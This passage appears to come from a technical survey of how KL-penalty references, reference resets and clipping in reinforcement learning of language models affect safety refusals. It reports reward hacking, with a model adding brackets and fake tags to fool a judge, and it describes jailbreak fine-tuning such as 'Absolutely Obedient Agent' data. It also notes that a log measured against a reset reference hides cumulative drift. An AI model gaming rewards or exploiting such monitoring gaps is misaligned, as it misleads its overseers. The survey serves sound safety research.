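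Resetting the reference put less safety training at risk for DeepSeek than it might for other developers. R1-Zero began as a base model with no safety training, and R1 was rewarded for harmlessness only in the last 400 steps of the second RL stage, after all the resets in the first stage. The same schedule would be riskier in a run that begins with a safety-tuned checkpoint, because the first reset would replace that checkpoint, the only model in the objective known to refuse harmful requests.

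The paper's main comparison of R1's training stages covers knowledge, coding, maths and instruction following, but not safety. The paper rates the finished model's own safety as moderate, about level with GPT-4o. The model was rated after a separate stage of safety training, so the rating is weak evidence of how the resets affected safety.

### What repeated resets do to the optimum

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show what happens if every round of training between resets runs to convergence. The first round has the optimum derived earlier, the original reference reweighted by the reward:

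$$\pi_1\propto\pi_0\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r}{\beta}\right)$$

The reset makes π₁ the new reference, so the second round multiplies by the same factor again:

$$\pi_2\propto\pi_1\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r}{\beta}\right)\propto\pi_0\,\exp\!\left(\frac{2r}{\beta}\right)$$

After i rounds the exponent is i·r/β, so i rounds at strength β have the same optimum as one run with a fixed anchor at strength β/i. For R1-Zero, 26 rounds at 0.001 would correspond to a single anchor at about 0.00004. This is a limiting case, since a round of 400 steps is unlikely to converge. The result also assumes that the reward stays the same. If it changes between rounds, as it did in NVIDIA's recipe, the exponents from each round add up.

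Invented numbers can illustrate the consequence for safety. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 95% of the time, the request is among the training prompts, and some flaw in the reward gives compliance 0.1 more than refusal. At β = 0.1, each round multiplies the odds of compliance by e, about 2.72:

| Completed rounds | Refusal rate | Divergence from the latest reference | Divergence from the original model |
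|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 87.5% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 72.0% | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 48.6% | 0.12 | 0.87 |

A fixed anchor at the same β would have stopped at 87.5%. To end three rounds at that level with resets, the developers would have to triple β to 0.3. The two right-hand columns matter for monitoring because a standard training log records the divergence from the latest reference. By the end of the third round, the logged divergence is about a seventh of the divergence from the original model, so a developer who watched only the log would see a series of modest changes.

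If refusal and compliance earn the same reward, the formula predicts no change in the refusal rate, however many resets there are. In real training, the rate can still drift through noise or as a side effect of learning something else, and each reset makes the drift so far harder to reverse. Suppose the refusal rate falls from 95% to 90%, though the change earns no reward. If the reference is still the original model and the penalty covers such prompts, the penalty pushes the rate back towards 95%. After a reset, the penalty holds it near 90% instead.

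Neither effect applies directly on a pure maths run, because a penalty that covers only maths prompts doesn't constrain refusal behaviour. But a reset can still matter indirectly by letting the model move further from its starting point on maths, which allows larger changes in weights that also affect other behaviour.

### Why a weaker anchor does not match resets

If the optimum were all that mattered, developers could skip the resets and use a smaller β. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on a standard RLHF task, summarising Reddit posts. They trained a reward model on preferences generated by a stronger "gold" reward model, trained the policies against the first model, and evaluated them with the gold one. With this arrangement, they could tell whether a policy had really improved or had only learned to exploit the weaker model's errors, which is known as reward hacking. They reset the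 reference every 200 steps and tuned β separately for each method. The table shows how often the gold model preferred a policy's summary to the reference summary:

| Model | Before RL | GRPO, fixed anchor | GRPO, with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

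Resets helped by 8 to 16 points in three cases and made almost no difference in the fourth. With the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, no fixed β did as well. One comparison was between a run with resets at β = 0.3 and a run with a fixed anchor at β = 0.06, which should be equivalent after five rounds according to the formula. Around that point, the two runs scored similarly on the reward model used in training, as the formula predicts, but the run with resets scored clearly higher on the gold model.

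Ackermann and colleagues also tried a schedule that kept the original reference and lowered the penalty to β/i in round i. In theory, each round has the same optimum as it would with resets. The schedule did better than a constant β but worse than resets. They suggest that a reset keeps the policy near the good region it found in the previous round, while the schedule keeps pulling it towards the original model, though more weakly each round.

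This is awkward for safety, because the advantage of resets over the schedule would then come from no longer pulling the policy towards the original model. A schedule might be the better compromise for a developer who cares about refusals. It can't prevent the loss of refusals that a flawed reward punishes, since both methods have the same optimum, but it still pulls somewhat against unrewarded drift from the original. It also needs no more memory, since both methods use one reference model.

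Resets worked less well on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. Compared with an ordinary KL penalty, they raised the win rate of Qwen2.5 models from 16.9% to 17.4% at 0.5 billion parameters, but lowered it from 27.6% to 27.1% at 1.5 billion and from 52.8% to 49.2% at 3 billion. Their advantage on summaries may therefore depend on the task or the reward model.

#### The flatness argument

Ackermann and colleagues argue that resets can help because they lead training to flat maxima, where small changes to the weights barely change the reward. They reason that a small gradient norm goes with a flat maximum, and that similar responses tend to get similar rewards there. If the true reward also varies smoothly, a large reward gap between two nearly identical responses must be an error in the reward model. They conclude that a policy that rarely produces such pairs stays where the reward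 model is accurate.

The third step has a precise form. Call a pair of responses sharp if they lie within a distance δ of each other but their modelled rewards differ by more than K. Let P be the probability that the policy produces a sharp pair, and let the true reward change by at most L per unit of distance. Then

$$\text{excess loss}\;\ge\;2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P$$

where σ is the logistic function, K is larger than Lδ, and the excess loss measures how much worse the reward model predicts preferences than the true reward would. With K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and sharp pairs 10% of the time, the excess loss is at least 0.013.

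The inequality shows only that a reward model with many sharp pairs is inaccurate. One without them can still be inaccurate, because it can be smoothly and consistently wrong. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that training could settle on such a flat but incorrect maximum. Their proof also assumes a policy that draws continuous actions from a bell-shaped distribution, whereas a language model picks discrete tokens, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two texts. For maths, it is doubtful that the true reward is smooth, since changing one digit can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

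The measurements fit the argument. After each reset in a summarisation run, the gradient norm jumped and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward had settled, the gradient norm, the policy's sensitivity to random weight changes and the reward model's error all fell. This implies that developers should train well past the plateau before resetting, and longer rounds did generally work better, though they took more compute. Resets also made little difference to DPO, a method that learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model, as expected if resets work by keeping the reward model accurate.

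#### An explanation that fits answer checkers

Reward-model accuracy can't easily explain gains in a run that uses an answer checker. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that doesn't require a faulty reward. It defines a policy's coverage by the average number of samples the policy needs to produce a best possible response, so lower is better. A model that succeeds one time in five needs five samples on average.

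They construct a problem with a single prompt on which the base model gives the best response at least one time in six. Ordinary policy-gradient training makes that response extremely rare before it recovers, even though the average reward rises throughout. They call this coverage collapse. It can happen because the size of an update to a response depends on how common the response is, so a common, fairly good response can crowd out a better one. The number of steps needed to come within ε of the maximum reward then grows exponentially with 1/√ε.

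No fixed anchor prevents this. For the model to come that close to the maximum, β must be roughly as small as ε, and a penalty that weak has little effect until most of the damage is done. Resets allow both a strong anchor and a high final reward, because each round can use a large β to keep the policy close to its latest snapshot while the improvements accumulate. If each round converges, the shortfall from the maximum reward after t rounds is at most β·log(C)/t, where C is the base model's coverage. With C = 5 and β = 0.5, the shortfall after ten rounds is at most 0.08. In the earlier example, where the model first answers the question correctly 20% of the time, a single round with the same β leaves a shortfall of 0.35.

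The full guarantees for practical algorithms cover a simplified model that trains only weights on top of fixed features, so they don't prove that coverage collapse stalled NVIDIA's runs. Huang and colleagues' "coverage-preserving" algorithms preserve the responses with the highest reward, so they protect a refusal only if the reward favours it. If the reward favours compliance even slightly, the same theorem implies that enough resets will make the model comply almost always.

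### Penalising the gradient instead

If flat maxima are the reason resets work, a developer can aim for them directly. Ackermann and colleagues drop the KL penalty and add a penalty on the size of the gradient, a technique known as gradient regularisation. One update works like this:

1. The model writes responses, and the algorithm computes the gradient of the loss, g₁.
2. It moves the weights a small distance ε along g₁ and computes a second gradient, g₂, on the same responses.
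3. It restores the weights and updates them with g₁ + γ(g₂ − g₁)/ε, where γ sets the strength of the penalty.

The difference between the gradients measures how quickly the slope is changing, so the extra term steers the model away from sharp peaks. In the maths runs, γ and ε were both 0.001, so the combined gradient was g₂. The method adds little time, since the update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while writing the responses took over seven seconds.

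On AlpacaFarm, gradient regularisation beat both the KL penalty and resets at all three model sizes, with a win rate of 59.2% for the largest model. The maths experiments used GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, with either an answer checker or a small language model as the judge:

| Final accuracy on GSM8K | Checker, 0.5B model | Checker, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
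|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Regularisation mattered most with the judge. Without any penalty, the smaller model learned to raise the judge's scores with extra brackets and invented tags, while its true accuracy collapsed. Gradient regularisation also helped on MATH, a harder set, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 57.6% instead of 54.8%. The gains over no penalty are more convincing than those over the KL penalty, because Ackermann and colleagues didn't tune β for maths. They used 0.05, which is 50 times R1's value and probably held the model back. They also didn't test resets on maths, so these results aren't evidence for or against resets in reasoning RL.

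Gradient regularisation may well prevent reward hacking, but unlike the KL penalty, it doesn't limit how far the model moves from its starting checkpoint. At a flat maximum of a maths reward, small weight changes barely affect maths scores, but refusals could still change a great deal while training reaches that maximum. The robust safety training described in the previous section applies a similar idea to a more relevant target, since it looks for policies whose neighbours score well on a safety reward.

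### Deciding when to reset

NVIDIA's developers reset the reference when scores stalled or fell, and DeepSeek's did so at fixed intervals. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, add a third rule, which updates the reference either every K steps or when a moving average of the per-token divergence passes a set target. Their best variant, trained on maths with Qwen3-4B, finished about 4 points above DAPO on AIME 2024 and about 6 above on AIME 2025. But it also used a different loss and clipping rule, and their main experiments don't isolate the effect of the resets.

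For safety, a large divergence is a reason to check what has changed. A rule that resets the reference when divergence is large instead makes the changed model the new reference, so the algorithm stops measuring the change. NVIDIA's resets after a jump in divergence have the same problem.

It would be safer to test the policy before each reset. Developers would measure its unsafe rate and over-refusal rate, and if either had worsened too much, they would keep the old reference or return to the last snapshot that passed. They should compare these rates with those of the original checkpoint, because if each snapshot only had to come within one percentage point of the previous one, 25 resets could add 25 points to the unsafe rate without failing a test. The test set also has to be large, because at an unsafe rate of 10%, a test with 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about one point.

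None of the studies of resets cited here applies such a rule or reports refusal rates before and after a reset. NVIDIA, DeepSeek and Zhang and colleagues measured task scores and training stability, and Ackermann and colleagues measured win rates, maths accuracy and the accuracy of the reward model. Measuring refusal rates would take little extra work, since a run with resets already produces the snapshots. Testing each snapshot on the same harmful and benign requests would show whether refusals decline from round to round, and a parallel run with a fixed reference would show how much of the decline is due to the resets.

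Elastic Reset, an older method, periodically moves the policy part of the way back towards its starting point instead of moving the reference towards the policy. As Ackermann and colleagues describe it, the algorithm keeps a moving average of the policy's weights. At each reset, it replaces the policy with that average and starts a new average from the initial model's weights. If the initial model is safety-tuned, these resets might preserve more of its refusals but lower the reward somewhat.

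## Choosing a safety-tuned reference and the prompts it covers

Developers can also keep the reference fixed but use a safety-tuned model. If a model learns to refuse harmful requests before its reasoning training begins, that checkpoint can be both the starting point of the RL run and its reference. The KL penalty then discourages the model from losing those refusals. But the penalty acts directly only on the prompts where the run computes it, so the choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of model.

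### Safety tuning first: Tülu 3

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) document this order in unusual detail in *Tülu 3*. They trained Llama 3.1 base models of three sizes in three stages and coined the name RLVR for the last. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 939,000 prompts, of which about 111,000 came from safety and non-compliance datasets. The second was DPO, which also included safety prompts. RLVR then started from the DPO checkpoint and penalised divergence from it. Its 29,946 prompts came from three sources, none of them a safety dataset: GSM8K, MATH and a set of instructions with checkable constraints, such as a required number of paragraphs.

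The table gives each checkpoint's average score on six safety benchmarks, where higher is safer. The benchmarks mostly measure refusals of harmful requests, but two also give credit for answering harmless ones.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

DPO reduced safety more than RLVR did at every size. In the 8B model, nearly three quarters of the fall in average safety during RLVR came from a set of 300 "Do Anything Now" jailbreak prompts, which tell the model to play a character without rules. Refusals of these prompts fell from 69.7% to 62.0%, while refusals on HarmBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, rose from 94.4% to 94.7%.

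These are small losses, but they don't show that the reference prevented larger ones. Lambert and colleagues tried several values of β, but they don't report safety scores for those runs, only target-task scores and overall averages. The two smaller models also learned little, gaining 1.7 points on MATH at 8B and 0.7 at 70B. The 405B model is a better test, since it gained 7.4 points on MATH while its safety score rose slightly. The KL penalty may have helped, or RLVR on these tasks may do little harm to safety.

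The anchor was somewhat stronger than in most reasoning recipes. A correct answer earned a reward of 10, so the 8B model's β of 0.05 is equivalent to 0.005 on the usual 0-to-1 reward scale, five times R1's value.

### Later recipes and the missing comparison

The Allen Institute for AI, which led Tülu 3, used a similar recipe for its OLMo 2 models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports a β of 0.1 for the 32-billion-parameter model, which was trained with GRPO. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which reproduces the OLMo 2 recipe, specifies the reference as a frozen copy of the model at the start of each stage. It has two RLVR stages, so the reference resets between them if the second starts from the model the first produced.

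For the next generation, *Olmo 3* (2025) describes safety tests during training and reports results after SFT, DPO and RL. Latif and colleagues ran their own tests on twelve of its 7-billion-parameter checkpoints. Five of these had gone straight from the pretrained base to RL, each with a different training objective:

| Olmo 3 7B checkpoint | Unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|
| Pretrained base | 39.0% |
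| RL from base, general tasks | 55.7% |
| RL from base, maths | 35.1% |
| RL from base, code | 25.7% |
| RL from base, mixed tasks | 20.2% |
| RL from base, instruction following | 10.3% |
| SFT, DPO and RL, reasoning model | 7.6% |
| SFT, DPO and RL, ordinary assistant | 3.9% |

Maths RL from the base model barely changed the unsafe rate, which ended at more than four times that of the reasoning model that had gone through SFT and DPO first. This suggests that developers can't expect maths training to add caution that the starting model lacks. But the comparison is between starting points, and the training data also differ. The objective clearly matters too, since runs from the same base ended 45 points apart.

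The usual reference is the last checkpoint before RL, but it may not be the safest one available. DPO raised the unsafe rate in both of the longer pipelines, and it also lowered safety in Tülu 3. Among the assistant checkpoints, the SFT one was the safest, with an unsafe rate of 3.0%.

None of these papers includes a controlled test that trains one safety-tuned checkpoint on maths twice, anchoring it to itself in one run and to its pretrained base in the other. The case for a safety-tuned reference therefore rests on the reasoning that a penalty can't preserve refusals that the reference doesn't make.

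### Adding harmful prompts to the penalty

Even with a perfectly safe reference, a penalty computed only on maths guarantees little about harmful requests, as the Fisher-information argument showed. The simplest remedy is a second KL term:

$$J=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{maths}}\big[r-\beta_1 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}})\big]-\beta_2\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{harmful}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{safe}})\big]$$

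At each step, the model also answers a few harmful prompts, and the algorithm compares its token probabilities with those of the safe checkpoint. These answers need no reward. The two strengths are independent, so developers can set β₁ to zero, which lets the model learn maths freely, and still use β₂ to preserve its refusals. The two references can also differ. In Tülu 3, for example, the SFT checkpoint could have served as the safe reference while RL started from the more capable DPO checkpoint.

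The bound from Pinsker's inequality now applies to the right prompts. If the average divergence over whole responses to harmful requests stays below 0.005, the unsafe rate on those requests can change by at most 5 percentage points. Refusals are often short, which makes such a limit more realistic than it would be for long maths solutions. The guarantee covers only the distribution of prompts in the penalty, however, so new kinds of jailbreak could still get through. The set should also include benign requests that look harmful, to keep over-refusal near the reference's level. (Beacon, a method discussed in a later section, applies its KL term only to benign prompts.)

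### Letting estimated risk set the strength

A more flexible version adjusts β to each batch of training data. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, developed one for supervised fine-tuning. One step works as follows:

1. A critic gives the batch a risk score s between 0 and 1.
2. The algorithm sets the weight of the KL penalty to β = β_min + (β_max − β_min)·s.
3. It gives the ordinary fine-tuning loss the remaining weight, 1 − β, and updates the model on the weighted sum.

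With invented limits of 0.1 and 0.9, the penalty would get 14% of the weight for a batch with a risk score of 0.05 and 86% for one with a score of 0.95. An optional moving average stops the weights from jumping between steps.

Goel and colleagues tested two critics. One is a linear classifier that uses the reference model's internal activations at the end of the prompt, before the model writes a response. Such classifiers separated harmful from benign inputs with an area under the ROC curve above 0.9 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). The other critic is a separate language model, gpt-oss-20b, which scores written responses. It can detect harm that depends on context but takes more compute.

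The main experiment fine-tuned five instruction-tuned models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful examples for 20 epochs. The average attack success rate rose from 3.9% to 96.9% with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 5.4% with the adaptive penalty. It rose to 8.8% with Constrained SFT, an existing method that mainly protects the first few tokens of a response.

That is strong protection, but this test gives little evidence about the value of adapting, because when all the data are harmful, a working critic gives every batch a high score and the method behaves much like a strong constant penalty. A second attack used 100 examples to train the models to call themselves an "Absolutely Obedient Agent" and agree to every request. The adaptive penalty helped less here, possibly because a critic scores such examples as less dangerous. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 3.4% to 16.0%, compared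 with 22.8% after ordinary fine-tuning.

Reasoning RL would make this problem worse. Maths prompts look harmless, so the critic would keep the penalty near its minimum for the whole run, even if the model became less likely to refuse harmful requests. The training mix would need to include risky prompts for the method to raise the penalty. The formula could use a reward instead of the supervised loss, but Goel and colleagues did not test it in RL.

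They describe the reference as a safe policy, but their formal definition gives "the base or instruction tuned model prior to alignment" as an example. A model from before safety training would not provide a reference for safe behavior. In the experiments, the reference appears to be the instruction-tuned model from which fine-tuning began.

### Reverse or forward divergence

The KL penalty so far has been the reverse KL, which averages over the policy's responses. The forward KL averages over the reference's responses instead:

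$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

Forward KL becomes large when the policy stops giving responses that the reference gives. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that this makes it better at preventing forgetting. In their experiments, models trained with a reverse KL penalty or no penalty could still solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before RL. On tasks outside the training domain, the reverse penalty did worse than no penalty.

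Their alternative, DPH-RL, first samples several answers to each training question from the starting model. It puts the questions that the model almost always gets right in one set and the rest in another. It then samples one more answer to each question in the first set and stores that answer only if it is correct. During RL, the model trains on the harder questions with the usual reward and no penalty, and on the stored answers with a forward KL penalty. This penalty raises the probability of the stored answers, which is ordinary supervised learning, so the model keeps practicing questions it could already answer. The method also doesn't need to keep a reference model in memory.

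With Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, trained on maths and database queries, DPH-RL beat GRPO both on the first attempt and when the model had many attempts. It also held up better on other tasks. But Li and colleagues measured forgotten skills, and it isn't obvious that forward KL is the better choice for refusals. Two hypothetical changes on a single prompt show the difference:

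| Change from reference to policy | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| A cautious answer becomes rarer, from 5% to 0.01% | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| A harmful answer becomes more common, from 0.01% to 5% | 0.26 | 0.05 |

Forward KL is about five times as strict as reverse KL in the first case, and the ratio is flipped in the second. The divergence is computed separately for each prompt, and a safe model almost always refuses a plainly harmful request, even if refusals are rare across all the prompts it receives. The main danger on such requests is that the model starts complying, which reverse KL penalises more. Forward KL is better for prompts where the reference is only occasionally cautious, such as a jailbreak that usually works on it. Li and colleagues also tried the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric compromise between the two.

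### The weight missing from GRPO's penalty

GRPO's penalty is nominally a reverse KL, but its K3 estimate has the wrong gradient. For a sampled token, the estimate is y − log y − 1, where y is the token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the current policy. In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues trace the error to a missing importance ratio, ρ. The estimate needs this weight because the tokens come from the sampling policy, but GRPO applies it only to the advantage. *DeepSeek-V3.2* restores ρ to the estimate.

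It might seem that this makes no difference just after sampling, when ρ is 1. But ρ depends on the weights being trained, so it contributes to the gradient even then. Differentiating the two versions at ρ = 1 shows how strongly each one pushes a sampled token's probability up or down:

$$\text{GRPO: }\ \beta\,(y-1)\qquad\qquad\text{corrected: }\ \beta\log y$$

In the earlier example, where a token's probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.00005, GRPO's weight is 9,999β and the corrected version's is 9.2β. When a token's probability has instead risen from 0.00005 to 0.5, GRPO pushes it down with a weight of about β, while the corrected version again uses 9.2β.

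The second case is more worrying for safety. Suppose training leads a model to begin its answers to harmful requests with a word that the reference almost never used there. GRPO's push against that word can't exceed β, however common the word becomes. Averaged over the tokens the policy might sample next, GRPO's weights give the gradient of the forward KL, which explains why GRPO penalizes new behaviour only weakly. A developer who adds harmful prompts to a GRPO penalty should therefore correct the estimator too.

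The correction works token by token, but Shah and colleagues point out that an unbiased gradient for the divergence over whole responses needs the ratio for the whole response, which is very noisy when responses are long. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely since sampling, the whole-response ratio is about 21,000. Zhang and colleagues tested their algorithm on maths benchmarks, so its effect on refusals is unknown.

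### Training a checkpoint to withstand later training

All these penalties require the developer of the reasoning run to cooperate. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* instead changes the safety training that comes before. Its method, FRPO, looks for a policy π that still earns a high safety reward after a later developer has changed it into some other policy Q:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \Big\{\min_{Q:\ \mathbb{E}_x D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|\pi)\,\le\,\kappa}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}[r]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big\}$$

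The inner minimum is the worst reward that any policy within an average divergence of κ could have. The worst policy has a familiar form. It is π reweighted by exp(−r/λ), which is the formula for the KL-penalised optimum with the sign of the reward reversed. Substituting it back, and treating λ as a setting to tune, replaces the average reward with

$$-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\big]$$

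For large λ this is close to the average reward minus its variance divided by 2λ, and as λ grows without limit the method becomes GRPO. A small λ makes bad responses count for much more. Suppose one policy always earns 0.8, while another earns 1 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest. Both have the same value under GRPO, but at λ = 0.2 FRPO gives the first a value of 0.8 and the second only 0.32. The second is more fragile, because a later run can lower its average reward just by making its existing bad responses more common.

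The experiments used Mistral-v0.1-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones to limit over-refusal. FRPO and GRPO reached similar safety by the end of this stage, but after supervised fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general instruction set, or on GSM8K, the FRPO models refused more of HarmBench's requests. Learning less does not explain the difference, since the FRPO version of Mistral scored 56.2% on GSM8K after fine-tuning and the GRPO version scored 55.5%. Mixing a few of the model's own answers to safety prompts into the GSM8K data preserved still more of the safety reward.

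Only one of the safety tests used RL for the later training, with rewards for helpful answers to 15,000 general prompts. Safety fell in every model, and the settings that preserved more safety produced slightly smaller gains in helpfulness. The paper's headline figure of 22 points is a difference in maths accuracy. After fine-tuning on code, a maths model trained with FRPO scored 64.5% on MATH500, while one trained with GRPO scored 42.3%.

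FRPO's safety has therefore not been tested in a reasoning RL run. The developers chose λ on the assumption that later runs would move the model by a KL divergence of about 0.02 to 0.3 per token, a range they took from short fine-tuning runs. The method does not prevent a run of thousands of steps from exceeding that range. However, it combines well with the other techniques, since a robust checkpoint can serve as the starting point and reference for a later RL run.

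### When the reference is itself flawed

A KL penalty that keeps the model close to the reference also preserves the reference's mistakes. The 8B Tülu 3 model failed to refuse 30% of the "Do Anything Now" prompts before RLVR began, and a penalty that held it exactly to that starting point on those prompts would have kept the failure rate at 30%. If the reference refuses too many benign questions, the penalty preserves that as well. Many safety-tuned checkpoints also refuse immediately, so a penalty towards one of them on harmful prompts would discourage a reasoning model from thinking before it refuses.

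These are good reasons to test a checkpoint before using it as a reference, and to prefer one that already writes out its reasoning. Developers can also copy the reference selectively. Li and colleagues store only correct answers, and the same filter would work for safety. Developers would sample the reference's responses to harmful and benign prompts, discard the bad ones, and apply the forward KL to the rest. But filtering can't help with a jailbreak that defeats the reference every time, because there is no good response to store. For those prompts, the policy needs a better teacher or a reward for safe answers.

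## Clipping updates without a reference model

Recipes that set β to zero usually keep GRPO's clipping rule, which limits how much changing a token's probability can improve the training objective in each round. Clipping needs no reference model because it compares the current policy only with the sampling policy, the version of the model that wrote the batch of responses. This helps keep training stable, but it doesn't limit how far the model can move from its starting checkpoint over a whole run. The case for training without an anchor therefore depends on evidence that RL causes little forgetting even without one.

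### When clipping stops the gradient

A gradient computed from a batch of responses is reliable only while the policy stays close to the one that wrote them. Researchers call this neighbourhood the trust region. One way to keep the policy inside it is a KL penalty towards the sampling policy, as He, Qu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*. PPO's clipped objective is a cheaper substitute, and GRPO inherited it. It uses the ratio ρ, a token's current probability divided by its probability at sampling. With the common setting ε = 0.2, the effect on a sampled token depends on its advantage:

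| Advantage | Ratio ρ | Effect of the reward term |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Below 1.2 | Pushes the token's probability up |
| Positive | Above 1.2 | None |
| Negative | Above 0.8 | Pushes the token's probability down |
| Negative | Below 0.8 | None |

Suppose the model gave a token a probability of 30% when it wrote a correct answer. In later updates on the same batch, raising that probability to 36% improves the training objective, but raising it further does not.

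A token's probability ratio can still exceed the clipping limit. Just after sampling, every ratio is exactly 1, so clipping cannot affect the first update, however large it is. If that update raises a token's probability from 30% to 50%, clipping removes the token's gradient but doesn't push the probability back down, as a KL penalty would. Even then, the probability can keep rising, because updates for other tokens change the same weights.

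In some runs, clipping has no effect. Chen and colleagues updated the model immediately after each round of sampling, so there was nothing to clip. The GRPO run by Latif and colleagues had a clipping limit of 0.2 but made only one update per batch, so the ratio was always 1.

### DAPO's higher upper limit

Because the limit is proportional, it restricts rare tokens most. *DAPO* gives the example of two tokens with probabilities of 1% and 90%. At ε = 0.2, the first can rise only to 1.2% in a round. The second has a ceiling of 108%, so the limit doesn't restrict its rise at all. *DAPO* reports that in early runs, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 20%. The model's responses also became nearly identical within some groups, which left little to learn from.

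DAPO therefore sets the upper and lower clipping limits separately. It raises the upper limit to 0.28, so a token with a 1% probability can reach 1.28%, and keeps the lower one at 0.2 because loosening it would push unlikely tokens towards zero probability. After the developers added this change to an already modified GRPO, the model's responses became more varied and its AIME 2024 score rose from 36 to 38. The complete recipe scored 50, so most of the improvement over the original score of 30 came from other changes.

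The title of *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the same asymmetry. Entropy here measures how varied the model's choices are. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) uses DAPO in all its RL stages so that a rare success, such as a bug fix that passes every test, can produce a large update. As written, its objective uses one ratio for the whole response, which is much stricter than using one for each token. A 1,000-token response reaches a limit of 1.2 once each token becomes about 0.02% more likely. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes removing clipping.

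A higher upper clipping limit lets any rare behaviour that earns reward spread faster. On maths prompts, that behaviour might be an unusual solution method. If the run also includes harmful requests and the reward favours compliance, it could be a compliant opening that the model almost never used before. DAPO trained only on maths and did not test safety.

### How small steps add up

Each new round of sampling sets every ratio back to 1. A token that starts at 1% and rises by a factor of 1.2 in each of 20 rounds therefore reaches

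$$0.01\times1.2^{20}\approx0.38$$

Every round stays within the limit, but the token ends up 38 times as likely as it was at the start. At DAPO's limit of 1.28, its probability could approach 100% by the nineteenth round. Decreases compound in the same way. If a model begins its answer to a harmful request with a refusal 95% of the time, five rounds at the lower limit of 0.8 reduce that to 31%.

A KL penalty with a fixed reference would measure the total change. In the twentieth round of the first example, the divergence from the previous round's policy is 0.009, but the divergence from the original policy is 1.1. (Both figures group all other tokens into one alternative.) The sampling policy changes with the model, so it is like a reference that resets every round. With 16 updates per round, R1-Zero's 10,400 steps would make 650 rounds.

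This is a worst case because it assumes that the token's probability moves in the same direction every round. If upward and downward pushes alternate, they largely cancel. But a reward can keep pushing in one direction for hundreds of rounds, and one that favours compliance only indirectly could do the same.

Clipping has the same coverage problem as the KL penalty. A pure maths run computes ratios only for tokens in maths solutions, so if refusals weaken as a side effect, no ratio measures the change, even within one round.

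### Mixing the original and latest policies

He and colleagues argue that a fixed anchor and clipping increasingly get in each other's way. Together they confine the policy to the overlap between two regions, one around the original model and one around the sampling policy, and this overlap shrinks as training moves the model away from its starting point. Their alternative combines two KL penalties in one objective:

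$$\mathbb{E}[A]-\beta\Big(\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+(1-\alpha)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\Big)$$

Here π₀ is the original model, π_t is the sampling policy, and α is the share of the penalty for diverging from the original. He and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a single penalty for diverging from a blended reference proportional to π₀^α·π_t^(1−α). The blend is a fixed anchor at α = 1 and resets every round at α = 0.

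Any α above zero limits the total drift. If every round converges and the advantages stay the same, the policy after t rounds is

$$\pi_t\propto\pi_0\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A}{\beta}\cdot\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^t}{\alpha}\right)$$

As t grows, this approaches the optimum for a fixed anchor of strength αβ. Whether that protects refusals depends on α. In the earlier example, a model refuses a request 95% of the time, a flawed reward gives compliance an extra 0.1, and β is 0.1. With constant resets, refusals eventually disappear. At α = 0.5, the refusal rate settles at 72%, but at α = 0.1 it settles at about 0.1%.

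The blend is more effective against drift that earns no reward. Each round's optimum removes a fraction α of the accumulated change in log-odds, so at α = 0.1, seven rounds reverse about half of a random drop in refusals. A reset would have made that drop part of the new reference. Like any KL penalty, the blend has this effect only on prompts in the training mix.

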